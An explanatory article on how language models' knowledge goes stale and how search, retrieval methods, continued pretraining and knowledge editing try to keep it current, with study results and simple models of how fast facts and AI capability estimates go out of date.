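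Developers have responded partly by telling models to search more readily. According to PromptLayer's *what we can learn from anthropics system prompt updates*, Anthropic used to have Claude answer questions about current news by mentioning its cutoff, but the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5 told it to search automatically. *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff*, an unofficial comparison by elvec1o, shows a new section labelled "search_first" at the top of the April 2026 prompt.

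Outsiders cannot easily check the current instructions. For its current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search off, but not the versions it uses with search on. When Willison asked Claude Fable 5.1 about its instructions, it described separate blocks, including one on web search, that do not appear in the published text. Instructions to search also cannot help when users have turned search off.

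### Deciding to search again

In a long conversation, an agent also has to judge whether something it looked up earlier is still true. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,864 conversations in which an agent had already used a tool and the user then asked a follow-up question. Some were about share prices or auctions, which change within minutes, and others about published specifications or archives, which hardly change. The researchers made three versions of each conversation, with a short, medium or long gap before the follow-up question. At least five people judged whether the agent should use the tool again or answer directly, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference.

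They scored each model as

alignment = ½ × (share of "use the tool" cases in which it used the tool + share of "answer directly" cases in which it did not).

An agent that always looks things up again scores 100% on the cases where people thought a new lookup was necessary and 0% on the cases where they didn't, for an average of 50%, the same as guessing. Without timestamps on the messages, none of the 18 models did much better than 55%. With timestamps, none got above 65%. Most models used the tool more often in both kinds of case. They also used it more in longer conversations, so they may have been treating the number of messages as a rough measure of elapsed time.

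The models seldom took the timestamps into account. Six small and medium-sized Qwen3 models mentioned one in fewer than 4% of their reasoning traces. A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Training small open models on the human preferences produced large gains. All of these models are at least a year old. The training result suggests that developers can teach this skill, but it doesn't show whether they have done so in current assistants.

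### Writing the query

A model bases its search query on what it has already learned, so an old assumption can lead it to old pages. In the earlier example of Google's Interactions API, a model that searches for how to read the "outputs" field will tend to find tutorials that use this old label, which will seem to confirm what it learned. A search for recent changes to the API would be more likely to find Google's announcement.

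A model asked to recommend the best AI system for a job might search for a comparison of the two leading systems in its training data. The search could return an accurate, well-sourced comparison of two products that newer ones have overtaken. Putting the current year in the prompt, as Google advises, would not give the model the names of the newer products. How often models write such queries is unknown.

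There is better evidence that one query is often not enough. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, models that could reason about their results and search again did much better on questions about several subjects. Claude 3 Haiku's score rose from 24% to 47%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 17% to 32%. But Llama's score on questions about a single recent fact fell from 80% to 65%. The researchers say repeated searches often return noisy, disorganised results, which a small model may be less able to sort through.

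A question can also leave out the words that the search needs. Some TIDE questions give a date and ask which rule applied at a later time, such as three years afterward. The researchers used the question itself as the query, so the search program could not match the later date, which the question does not state. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 48% of these questions correctly with search and 68% with the right documents in its prompt. GPT-5.2 had the next-best score with search, 32%, and scored 60% with the documents. A model could work out the date first and include it in the query.

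### Choosing between versions of a fact

A search index may hold several versions of the same fact. Many retrieval systems convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, do the same for the query, and return the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. Two versions of a customs rule may differ only in a rate and a date, so their numbers are almost identical and the system has little basis for ranking the current version higher.

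Sobhani and colleagues used a system of this kind that returned up to ten clauses per question. It worked well for questions about one named document, 94% of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly, but badly for questions that required the whole history of a rule. GPT-5.2 put a series of changes in the right order 66% of the time when given the full documents but only 31% with search, because the search had missed some of the changes.

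Liu and colleagues designed a method called Chronos to deal with this. It first has the model extract the names and the relevant time window from the question. It then scores each stored fact as

score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × exp(−distance / τ),

where similarity measures closeness in meaning and distance is the time between the fact's date and the window, or zero if the date falls inside it. The setting α determines how much meaning counts relative to time, and τ how quickly the score falls with distance. Suppose that α is 0.5 and τ is 30 days. A fact from inside the window with a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.90. A fact from 60 days outside it with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.45 + 0.07 = 0.52, so the first fact ranks higher despite its weaker match in meaning.

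Chronos then arranges the facts in an event graph, a timeline with links between successive events that involve the same person or organisation. The model adds older events from memory and can search again for anything missing. It then answers from a written version of the timeline and of each subject's history. With Chronos, GPT-4o scored 96% on questions about single recent facts, 67% on those involving several dates and 71% on those involving several subjects. It scored 64% on facts from before 2024, compared with 10% for ordinary retrieval. Without the step that adds older events from memory, that 64% fell to 6%, which supports the explanation that the collection of recent facts had crowded out what the model already knew.

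The event graph recovered most of what ordinary retrieval had lost, but it still failed on a third of the questions about several dates. It also depends on every fact having a reliable date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested a simpler method that ranks results partly by how recent they are. For each medical or legal question, the results contained one current document and two outdated ones. When the dates were accurate, the method made outdated documents mislead the model 5 to 10 percentage points less often. Without dates the benefit was small, and wrong dates could push an outdated document to the top.

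Deleting old versions would make the choice easier, but *StaleBench* (2026), a test of outdated information in agents' stored memories, warns against this when the old versions are part of the record, as in audits or legal compliance. For example, a trader disputing a 2019 customs bill needs the rate that applied then.

Even when a search finds the right page, the model may get an old copy of it. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) studied how the search services of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google fetch web pages. They set up websites, planted secret codes in the pages and logged every visit. If a service answered a new question with the correct code without visiting the site again, it must have kept a copy of the page. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reused copies across users' accounts and largely ignored the sites' instructions about how long to keep a copy. After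 a page changed, answers could reflect the old version for about 30 minutes to a day or more.

A delay of this length hardly matters for a question about a chief executive who took over last year, but it matters for breaking news or an urgent correction. The answer does not show how old the copy is. A page that failed to load can also stay out of answers after its owner has repaired it, and none of the services read text that appears only when a browser runs the page's JavaScript. A model may therefore miss an update that a person visiting the same page would see.

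### When documents and memory disagree

A knowledge conflict arises when a model's input contradicts what it learned in training. The model can then err by holding on to an outdated belief, as when Gemini dismissed accurate news reports as satire, or by giving up a correct belief because of an outdated document.

Ahmed and colleagues measured the second mistake. They collected 317 reversals of official advice or rules in medicine, law, software and online platform policy. For each, they wrote two short documents in the same format, one with the current advice and one with the old. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly without a document, so every error that followed was due to the outdated text.

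A single outdated document, labelled only with its year, changed 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt also included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. The models followed current documents 97–100% of the time. Larger models were not reliably less likely to be misled by outdated documents. In a separate test, an outdated document changed 74 of 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right.

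These rates do not measure how often search misleads people, because a real search usually returns several pages, some of them current. But they show how much the benefit of search depends on the quality of the results. Suppose a model knows the current answer to 60% of a set of questions, half of the documents it finds are current, and it always follows the current ones. Current documents then correct half of its wrong answers, a gain of 20 percentage points. If the model gives up a correct answer 37% of the time when the document is outdated, it loses 0.5 × 60 × 0.37, or about 11 points, and search raises its accuracy to about 69%. If it does so 75% of the time, it loses 22.5 points and its accuracy falls to 57.5%, slightly worse than without search. A developer who tells a model to trust its documents should therefore be confident that they are up to date.

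For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document but told them the question was being asked either while the advice was still valid or after it was outdated. The date alone made little difference to the answers. When the prompt stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen 2.5 72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 cases when this information was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller models improved much less.

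The larger models could therefore use an expiry date but seldom inferred that advice had expired. Web pages rarely give an expiry date, because their writers don't know when the advice will change. In law, the newer text often names the rule it replaces, so a model that retrieves only the old rule cannot tell from that text that the rule has ended. Publishers could help by adding a notice to the old page when they publish its replacement.

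Two pieces of text in the prompt can also contradict each other. In another part of TIDE, the prompt included a confident but false statement about which rule applied, like one a user might paste from an old document. Even with clauses from the official documents placed above the false statement, no model answered more than 25% of these questions correctly. Some of the wrong answers may have had only the date wrong, but the scores were still far below those on most other questions. So a user who pastes an old rule into a question may get an answer based on it, even after the model has found the new one.

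### Assumptions that a model never looks up

The question about Maduro contained the news, which gave ChatGPT a reason to check, but many outdated beliefs never come up in a question. For example, an agent planning a small company's move to new accounting software may search for prices and reviews but rely on memory for the tax threshold, the filing deadline and the name of the government's online service. If the threshold has changed, a better search engine will not help, because the agent never looks it up, and the finished plan will still look complete. In the programming test by Cipollone and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 likewise never used its search tool.

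Long tasks make the problem worse. If a plan rests on 30 unchecked assumptions, each with an independent 2% chance of being out of date, the chance that at least one is out of date is 1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%. Looking up all 30 would be slow and expensive, and the agent would first have to recognise them as assumptions. The probe developed by Elbadry and colleagues could help choose which ones to check, but they tested it on direct questions about who holds a post, not on assumptions made within a longer task.

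Developers can require a search for subjects they know change often, such as prices, laws, software versions and the names of AI models. They can also put news into the prompt, as Anthropic did with its notice about two suspended models. Both methods work only for changes that somebody has thought of in advance, but retraining a model on newer text can replace outdated assumptions that nobody has identified.

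## Updating the model itself

Developers have four main ways to put new knowledge into a model's weights. They can train a new model from scratch, continue pretraining an existing one on recent text, fine-tune it on documents written about particular new facts, or edit the weights that produce a particular answer. Training from scratch costs the most and editing the least, but the cheaper methods can damage the model's existing knowledge.

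### Training from scratch

To train a new model from scratch, a developer adds recent text to the corpus, starts from random weights and repeats pretraining, post-training and testing. The model learns from old and new text together, so it has no earlier knowledge to lose. But the developer has to pay again to train it on everything the previous model had learned. The new model can still pick up outdated facts from old copies of web pages.

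### Continued pretraining and forgetting

In continued pretraining, the developer trains the existing weights further on recent text, usually with smaller adjustments than before. This reuses most of the earlier work. The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old knowledge while a model learns something new. The same weights encode old and new knowledge, and if the training text is all new, damage to old knowledge does not raise the prediction error, so training does nothing to prevent it. Zhao and Zhu observed this effect in small models that learned biographies in date order.

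The usual remedy is replay, which mixes older text into each update so that forgetting that text raises the training error. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested replay on 114 monthly releases of Common Crawl, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then updated it 113 times with about 2.9 billion tokens each. For comparison, they also trained seven models from scratch, with cutoffs roughly two years apart.

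The table shows how far each approach's perplexity was above or below that of a model trained from scratch on all the months together. Lower perplexity is better.

| Approach | Text from earlier months | Text from the current month |
|---|---|---|
| Updates with new text only | +8.5% | −1.1% |
| Updates with half new and half old text | +0.7% | +0.7% |
| The same, with adjustments that shrink over the years | −0.2% | +1.6% |
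| Updates with an equal share from every month so far | +0.1% | +4.5% |
| New model from scratch every two years | −0.3% | +3.8% |

Without replay, the model was best on the current month and worst on past months. Giving every month an equal share of the training text prevented nearly all the forgetting, but by the end less than 1% of the text in each update was new. Using half new and half old text was a better compromise. Two other remedies, making smaller adjustments and protecting the weights that matter most for old text, reduced forgetting less than replay did.

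The initial training and the 113 updates together took 2.6 times less computation than training the seven models from scratch. This comparison somewhat favours updating, because the updated model had been trained on 440 billion tokens by the end, and the last model trained from scratch on only 220 billion. When both had been trained on 220 billion, the best updated models still performed worse.

The right amount of replay also depends on the subject. When half the training text was old, perplexity on current documentation for the fast-changing library PyTorch rose from about the reference level to 3% above it. On documentation for the older library NumPy, perplexity fell from 7% above the reference level to 4% above it. Old web text contains a lot about NumPy but little that is useful about recent versions of PyTorch. Replay mattered less for the names in Wikipedia articles, probably because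 later crawls repeat older facts.

These results come from small models before post-training, and mostly measure how well the models predict text, not whether they answer correctly. On 22 general tests, the final updated models scored 48.8–50.1%, compared with 50.6% for the last model trained from scratch. A developer who updates a base model this way also has to repeat post-training to get an assistant.

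### Fine-tuning on generated documents

Shortly after an event, there may be too little text about it for a model to learn from, so a developer can have another model write more. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented events set between 2030 and 2035, such as a typhoon in Japan, a British general election and the 2034 football World Cup.

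Real events make poor test material because they soon enter the training data of newer models. Researchers have often used false statements instead, such as the claim that the United Kingdom is in Oceania. But such a claim contradicts many other things a model has learned, including which countries play in the European football championship. An invented future event is new to every current model and contradicts much less.

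To create the events, the researchers took the structure of real ones from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had a language model fill it with new names, places and numbers. They kept known facts about the future, such as the venue of a scheduled tournament. Then people checked that each event made sense on its own (a typhoon's wind speed had to match its severity) and that no two events conflicted. They discarded and regenerated about 27% of the events and corrected 35% of the people, places and other entities in the rest. The result, called ParallelEvents, covers 41 events and took about 350 hours to build.

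Their update method, Synapse, has two main stages. In the first, GPT-4.1 writes 6 to 15 news articles about each event, and the model trains on them by predicting the next token. In the second, GPT-4.1 writes questions with a good and a bad answer to each, and the model trains to prefer the good one. The bad answer may be outdated, invented or a needless refusal. If a question has no available answer, the good response is to decline. Half of the examples in the second stage are general ones unrelated to the events, which serve the same purpose as replay.

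The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B after the researchers added 542 facts. The last column covers questions about likely effects, such as what a disaster would do to insurance premiums.

| Method | All questions | One fact | Several linked facts | Likely effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge editing (average of four methods) | 6% | 7% | 3% | 10% |
| 32 retrieved facts in the prompt | 64% | 96% | 44% | 41% |
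| Synapse | 74% | 88% | 44% | 84% |
| Synapse with 10 retrieved facts in the prompt | 80% | 99% | 55% | 77% |

Simpler fine-tuning reached only 12%. Methods that look up chains of facts step by step averaged 17%, mainly because the model declined to answer 73% of the questions.

Synapse's advantage over putting facts in the prompt comes entirely from the questions about likely effects. It did worse on single facts, often because it got an exact number wrong, and about equally well on linked facts. Part of its advantage may come from a greater willingness to answer. The methods that put facts in the prompt declined 44% of the questions about effects, while Synapse had trained the model not to decline needlessly. An answer also counted as correct if it named one relevant effect and the right trend. For anyone who needs exact details, the combination of training and retrieval has the strongest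 result in the table.

The test puts knowledge editing at a disadvantage because editing works by changing what a model already associates with a name, and many of the names were new. All the models were small, with 4 to 8 billion weights. The researchers added the facts in one batch, so the results don't show whether a second update would erase the first.

Training on the event material alone also caused forgetting. Llama's score on PopQA, a test of general factual knowledge, fell from 33% to 27%, and its score on an instruction-following test fell from 23% to 14%. With the general examples included, the scores were 31% and 25%. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the model on 100 altered facts alone, and it then correctly answered only 10% of questions about unaltered facts. Adding examples of unaltered facts to the training raised this to 52%, close to the 54% scored by a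 model trained on neither.

Writing the material for 542 facts took about 18 hours, and training took another 8 hours on two data-centre chips. The material came to 3.7 million tokens, or almost 7,000 per fact. The method takes little compute compared with pretraining, but somebody has to choose the facts, so it can't correct outdated assumptions that nobody has noticed.

### Editing a single fact

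Many knowledge-editing methods treat a layer of the model as a lookup table. The layer receives a list of numbers k that represents the subject of a question and multiplies it by a grid of weights W. Later layers turn the result, Wk, into an answer. The editing program first searches for a result v that would make the model give the new answer. It then looks for a change Δ to the weights such that

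(W + Δ)k = v.

The smallest change that does this is

Δ = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

The same change applies to every other subject that passes through the layer. For a subject represented by k′, the output shifts by a(v − Wk), where a = kᵀk′ / (kᵀk) measures how much the two subjects overlap. If a is 0, the second subject's output doesn't change. If a is 0.3, it shifts 30% as much as the edited subject's, which may be enough to change a correct answer.

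Two widely used methods, ROME and MEMIT, use more careful versions of this calculation. ROME edits one fact at a time, and MEMIT edits many together. A later method, AlphaEdit, allows only changes that leave a stored sample of other knowledge untouched. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, found that editing a fact damaged other facts more often when their representations were close to that of the edited fact, as the formula would suggest.

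### What should change along with the edited fact

One of the edits in *MQuAKE* (2023), a test of edited models, changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak. The edited model should also change several of its other answers while keeping many the same.

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Who is married to the British prime minister? | Carrie Johnson | Akshata Murty |
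| Who heads the government of the country whose capital is London? | Boris Johnson | Rishi Sunak |
| What office does Rishi Sunak hold? | Chancellor of the Exchequer | Prime minister |
| Which party does the prime minister belong to? | Conservative | Conservative |
| What is the capital of the United Kingdom? | London | London |
| Where was Boris Johnson born? | New York | New York |
| Who was prime minister in 2020? | Boris Johnson | Boris Johnson |

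A simple rule fails on the question about the party. The answer depends on who is prime minister, but it doesn't change here because both men belong to the same party. The last question is especially hard for editing because, as Liu and colleagues point out, most methods overwrite the old answer without preserving it as a fact about the past.

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a test called RippleEdits from thousands of edits and questions about related facts. They counted only edits that had worked and related questions that the model could answer beforehand. Even so, the editing methods averaged only 38–66% accuracy on the related questions. In most of the failures they examined, the edited model gave a new wrong answer or none at all, rather than keeping the old one. Putting the new fact in the prompt after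 the words "Imagine that", without changing the weights, worked better than any of the editing methods.

Newer methods have improved on this, but not enough to be reliable. Huang and colleagues tested five of them on GPT-J, an open model from 2021. On average, the edited model gave the right new answer for 63% of the related facts that should have changed, and no longer gave the right answer for 65% of those that should have stayed the same. They then developed a method that plans the changes to a group of related facts together and rejects edits that look risky. On Llama 3 8B, it scored 58–73% on three measures of facts that should change and 64–72% on two measures of facts that should not. The other methods' best scores were 49–69% and 50–59%. The researchers helped all the methods in this comparison by giving them related facts to edit along with the main one.

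Without that help, some consequences may not follow at all. *SUIT* (2025) tested three methods on 100 single edits about well-known subjects. The edited models got every question like "Who heads the government of the country whose capital is London?" wrong. With one of the methods, AlphaEdit, the model correctly answered every question that used another name for the edited subject, so the edit had changed the fact itself but not what followed from it.

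An edited model can also contradict itself. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, gave that answer, and then corrected it to Paris. After being edited with AlphaEdit, Llama 3.1 8B contradicted the new fact in nearly 30% of cases, including on questions designed to bring up the old answer. Testing with false facts exaggerates the problem, since the old answer is correct. But with plausible real-world updates, the rate still reached 34% for some methods.

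*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) found that models adopt a new fact better when a story explains the change, and this held for every dataset and method it tested. When the researchers made an unedited Qwen model begin its reply with the new fact, it went on to deny that fact 96% of the time. The rate fell to 7% when they first gave it a story about why the fact had changed, such as an agreement to move a tower. They then trained models to reason as if they had read the story. On real-world updates, these models contradicted themselves as little as 0.5% of the time and correctly answered up to 85% of the questions that combined several facts. Training took about nine and a half minutes for a single fact on one consumer graphics card, or 55 seconds per fact in a batch of 90.

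### Thousands of edits in a row

Keeping a model current takes many edits. Vietnam's 2025 reform alone replaced more than 10,000 wards and communes. Each edit slightly disturbs the model's other knowledge, and the disturbances add up.

In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to two models with about 7 billion weights each. In three of the five combinations of model and method, the edited model scored no better than guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The AlphaEdit method, for example, lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's score from 63% to 28%. The usual checks on editing did not detect the damage, because the new facts were in place and unrelated facts appeared intact. The number of edits probably matters a great deal, since Li, Zhang and colleagues found no loss on MMLU after AlphaEdit made 90 edits to Qwen 2.5 7B in one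 batch.

Even edits that passed the general test did harm. Anand made the same 1,000 edits to Qwen with a gentle form of fine-tuning, and its MMLU score did not change. The model then answered questions about unedited facts, with one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading document in its prompt. Its accuracy fell from 59% to 47%, or to 45% when Anand used MEMIT instead. Random weight changes of the same size barely affected a related measure of how well the model chose between its memory and a document, so the damage came from the editing itself.

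This test was deliberately difficult, since a real search would not always return a misleading document. On the other model, Mistral, the size of the effect on the related measure also varied threefold depending only on the order of the edits. But the result matters for anyone combining editing with search, because edits meant to reduce the model's dependence on search can make it worse at using what the search finds.

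Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, attribute the loss of general ability to repeated edits, which gradually disrupt a few dominant patterns in the weights. Protecting those patterns preserved most of the model's abilities through up to 20,000 edits. *EngramEdit* (2026) instead edits only a separate store of entries for short word sequences. After 5,000 edits, its model kept more than 96% of its average score on six general tasks. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that its method also held up over 20,000 short edits, while most others declined sharply after 5,000.

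Longer statements are harder to add. In *ManiEdit* (2026), models edited with two existing methods scored nearly zero on three language tasks after 100 free-text edits, while the paper's own method maintained performance through 500. The newest methods can therefore make many more edits than older ones without a collapse in general test scores, but Anand's results show that such tests can miss other kinds of damage.

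Editing also works poorly on knowledge that is not stored as a single fact. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that changing the year a model states leaves the year its verbs imply almost unchanged.

### Why developers release new models instead

No major general-purpose assistant is publicly known to keep learning through weight updates after release. Developers give each model a fixed cutoff and release new models with later cutoffs. When an assistant remembers a user's preferences from an earlier conversation, it is usually because the software has added saved notes to its input.

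The research suggests several reasons why developers release new models instead of updating existing ones, although they may have others. No method of continued training has matched training from scratch on every measure, and edits can do damage that standard checks miss. Releasing a new model also lets the developer improve abilities along with knowledge. Customers who have tested their software with one version of a model would not want the model's behaviour to change every night under the same name. If a public model learned directly from its users or from the latest web pages, people could plant false information in it.

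Fixed weights also make safety testing manageable, because the results apply to the version that people use. After an update, the developer can't assume that the results still hold. Zheng and colleagues asked their updated models 258 questions that the models had no way to answer, such as the exact temperature during an invented hurricane. Olmo 3 7B declined 77% of them before the update but only 66% afterwards, even though its training had included general examples and practice in declining. Llama improved slightly, from 81% to 83%, so one model's result would not have predicted the other's.

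These questions show that adding facts can change how a model behaves when it should hold back, though they do not test whether it helps with dangerous requests or resists manipulation. Anand's results show that a general test can miss such changes in behavior. A developer who updated a model every month would therefore need to repeat its safety tests after each update, including tests on subjects the update was not meant to affect.

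## What happens when the world changes faster

A released model's knowledge ages until a newer model replaces it. How many of its answers go out of date depends on how long that takes and how fast the world changes.

### A simple model

The calculation here is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that every fact a model knows has the same chance of changing, at a rate of r per year, and that facts change independently of one another. The chance that a fact is still true after a years is exp(−r × a), so

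stale share = 1 − exp(−r × a).

At r = 0.1, a fact lasts ten years on average, and about 10% of the model's facts are stale when its knowledge is one year old. At r = 0.5, a fact lasts two years on average, and the stale share is 39%. The share depends only on the rate multiplied by the age of the model's knowledge, so halving the age only offsets a doubling of the rate. To bring the share back to 10% at the higher rate, a developer would have to cut the age from one year to about ten weeks.

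Many conclusions depend on several facts. If a conclusion needs k independent facts, it is safe only while all of them hold, so k × r replaces r in the formula. Five facts at r = 0.1 give a 39% chance that at least one has changed, the same chance as for one fact at r = 0.5. A plan based on a few slow-changing facts can therefore go out of date as quickly as a plan based on one fast-changing fact.

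Most importantly, the formula leaves out that changes come together. Vietnam's reform changed the province, district and ward of many addresses on one day. If five facts always change together, the chance that at least one is stale falls from 39% to 10%, but if one is stale, all five are. Such errors are harder to catch because the outdated facts agree with each other, so checking one against another doesn't reveal the errors. But a model given information about the reform can correct them all.

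Facts also change at very different rates. If 90% of facts never change and the rest change at a rate of 1 per year, the average rate is still 0.1, but the stale share is only 6% after one year and 10% after five, compared with the formula's five-year figure of 39%. The lower overall share would be of little help to a user who asks mostly about the changing tenth, since 63% of those facts are stale after a year. The formula also assumes that the model knew everything correctly at its cutoff. On subjects where the effective cutoff is earlier, the model's knowledge is older and a larger share of it is stale.

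### How far behind a picture of AI falls

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many AI benchmarks into a single scale. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The points have no natural meaning, but for comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, released just over a year later, scores 150. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above the earlier trend.

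The table shows how far behind a model's picture of the best AI would have been on 9 November 2026, the day Fable 5.2 came out, if the model had learned every score up to its cutoff.

| Knowledge age | Best system the model could know | Points behind on the trend | Points behind in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 | 12 |
| 6 months | GPT-5.5 Pro | 7 | 12 |
| 12 months | GPT-5 Pro | 14 | 24 |

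The actual gaps are large partly because a record was set that day. At the end of August, nothing had beaten Claude Fable 5 since June, and a three-month-old picture was less than one point behind. Ten weeks later, a picture of the same age was 12 points behind. Because progress comes in jumps, the age of a model's knowledge is a poor guide to how wrong it is about AI at any given moment. The scores are also uncertain, with a 90% interval of 159 to 166 for Claude Fable 5.

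The leading system changes even faster. Among reasoning models, the lead changed 12 times in the 21 months to June 2026, or about seven times a year, according to Epoch AI's data. At that rate, the formula gives an 82% chance that a model's information about the leader is out of date three months after its cutoff. Few models are released that soon, so most are probably wrong about the leader from the day they come out.

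Another common measure is the length of task that AI can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks and has models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's results to estimate the model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model would complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time of this measure at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024.

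METR published new results with longer tasks in November, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A picture that is a months old is then too low by a factor of

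2^(a / 3.6),

which is 1.8 after three months, 3.2 after six and 10 after twelve. A model with a year-old picture would expect AI to manage half a day's work when it can now manage a week's.

However, the amount of progress behind a tenfold increase in time horizon depends on the starting point. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

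AI also does worse on real work than these tests suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths at an 80% success rate, as estimated from Epoch's index, with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). A model that corrected its picture of AI from benchmarks alone could therefore expect too much of other systems on work that needs judgement.

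The pace may be rising. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. According to Newsroom America, a METR study from November found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. That finding is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. If public releases came twice as fast, a model's knowledge would have to be half as old for its picture of AI to stay as accurate as it is now.

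### Shorter lags and readier search

There is a good case that stale knowledge is becoming less of a problem. The argument is that developers now release models sooner after the cutoff and that the models search more readily for information they lack. As a rough check of the first claim, the table gives release lags in months, using developers' stated cutoffs and release dates mostly from Epoch AI and Jozefiak. As before, a cutoff that names only a month counts as the end of that month.

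| Developer | Released in 2024 | Released in 2025 | Released in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 2 | Claude Haiku 4.5: 2.5 | Claude Opus 5: 2; Claude Fable 5.2: 4 |
| Google | – | Gemini 3 Pro: 10 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 13; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 5 |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B: 11 | Llama 4: 7 | No cutoff found |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 6 | GPT-5: 10 | GPT-6 Astra: 4; GPT-6.2 Astra: 6 |
| xAI | – | Grok 4: 7 | Grok 4.6: 6 |

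Lags at OpenAI and Google have shortened a good deal since 2025, but this is not a steady trend across the industry. OpenAI's newest model has about the same lag as GPT-4o had in 2024. Anthropic's lag was already two months in 2024, so it had little room to fall. Meta's apparent improvement depends on which models are compared, because Llama 3.1 had the same cutoff as Llama 3.3 and came out only seven months after it. The lag also depends on which date is used as the cutoff. Haiku 4.5's lag rises from two and a half months to seven and a half if it is counted from Anthropic's date for reliable knowledge instead of the end of the training data.

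A large cut in the lag between a model's knowledge cutoff and its release reduces the age of its knowledge by a smaller proportion, because people keep using the model after its release. OpenAI's lag fell from ten months for GPT-5 to four for GPT-6 Astra. If people use each model for six months, the age of its knowledge at the end of that time falls from sixteen months to ten, a reduction of three eighths. If the world began to change twice as fast in the meantime, the rate of change times the age of the knowledge (r × a) would still rise by a quarter.

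Search could make a bigger difference. In a test by Liu, Cao and Li, a single search removed most of GPT-4o's errors on simple questions about recent facts. If search replaced 80% of a model's stale facts with current ones, it would more than offset a fivefold increase in the rate of change. At an age of one year, the stale share for r = 0.5 would fall from 39% to 8%, compared with 10% for r = 0.1 without search.

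### Where fast change outruns search

The opposing view is that search works worst where change is fastest, because it can find only what somebody has published, and careful assessments take time. METR usually takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a new model. On 8 May 2026, its public list had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, all released in April, and METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. It published results with longer tasks more than six months later.

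A search can also return a well-researched page that is already out of date. Epoch AI's analysis of the 14-point trend uses data from 1 September 2026, in which the best score is Claude Fable 5's 162. A model that found this page in December and took 162 as the current record would underestimate it by 12 points. If the leader changes seven times a year, a month-old page gives the wrong leader about 44% of the time.

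This delay affects some facts much more than others. A developer announces a new model on the day of its release, and governments often publish a law before it takes effect, so a search can find these facts at once. But it takes weeks or months to find out how good the model is or how courts apply the law. A language model that searches well may therefore find that a newer system exists but still estimate its abilities from those of the previous one.

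Faster change also makes a model more likely to rely on outdated assumptions that it never looks up, if it learned what needs checking from a slower period. At r = 0.1, checking a fact once a year keeps the chance that it is stale below 10%. At r = 0.5, the chance reaches 39% with yearly checks, and the model would have to check every eleven weeks to keep it below 10%. Even with the search that fixes 80% of stale facts, a conclusion that needs five facts at r = 0.5 has about a one in three chance of depending on at least one stale fact.

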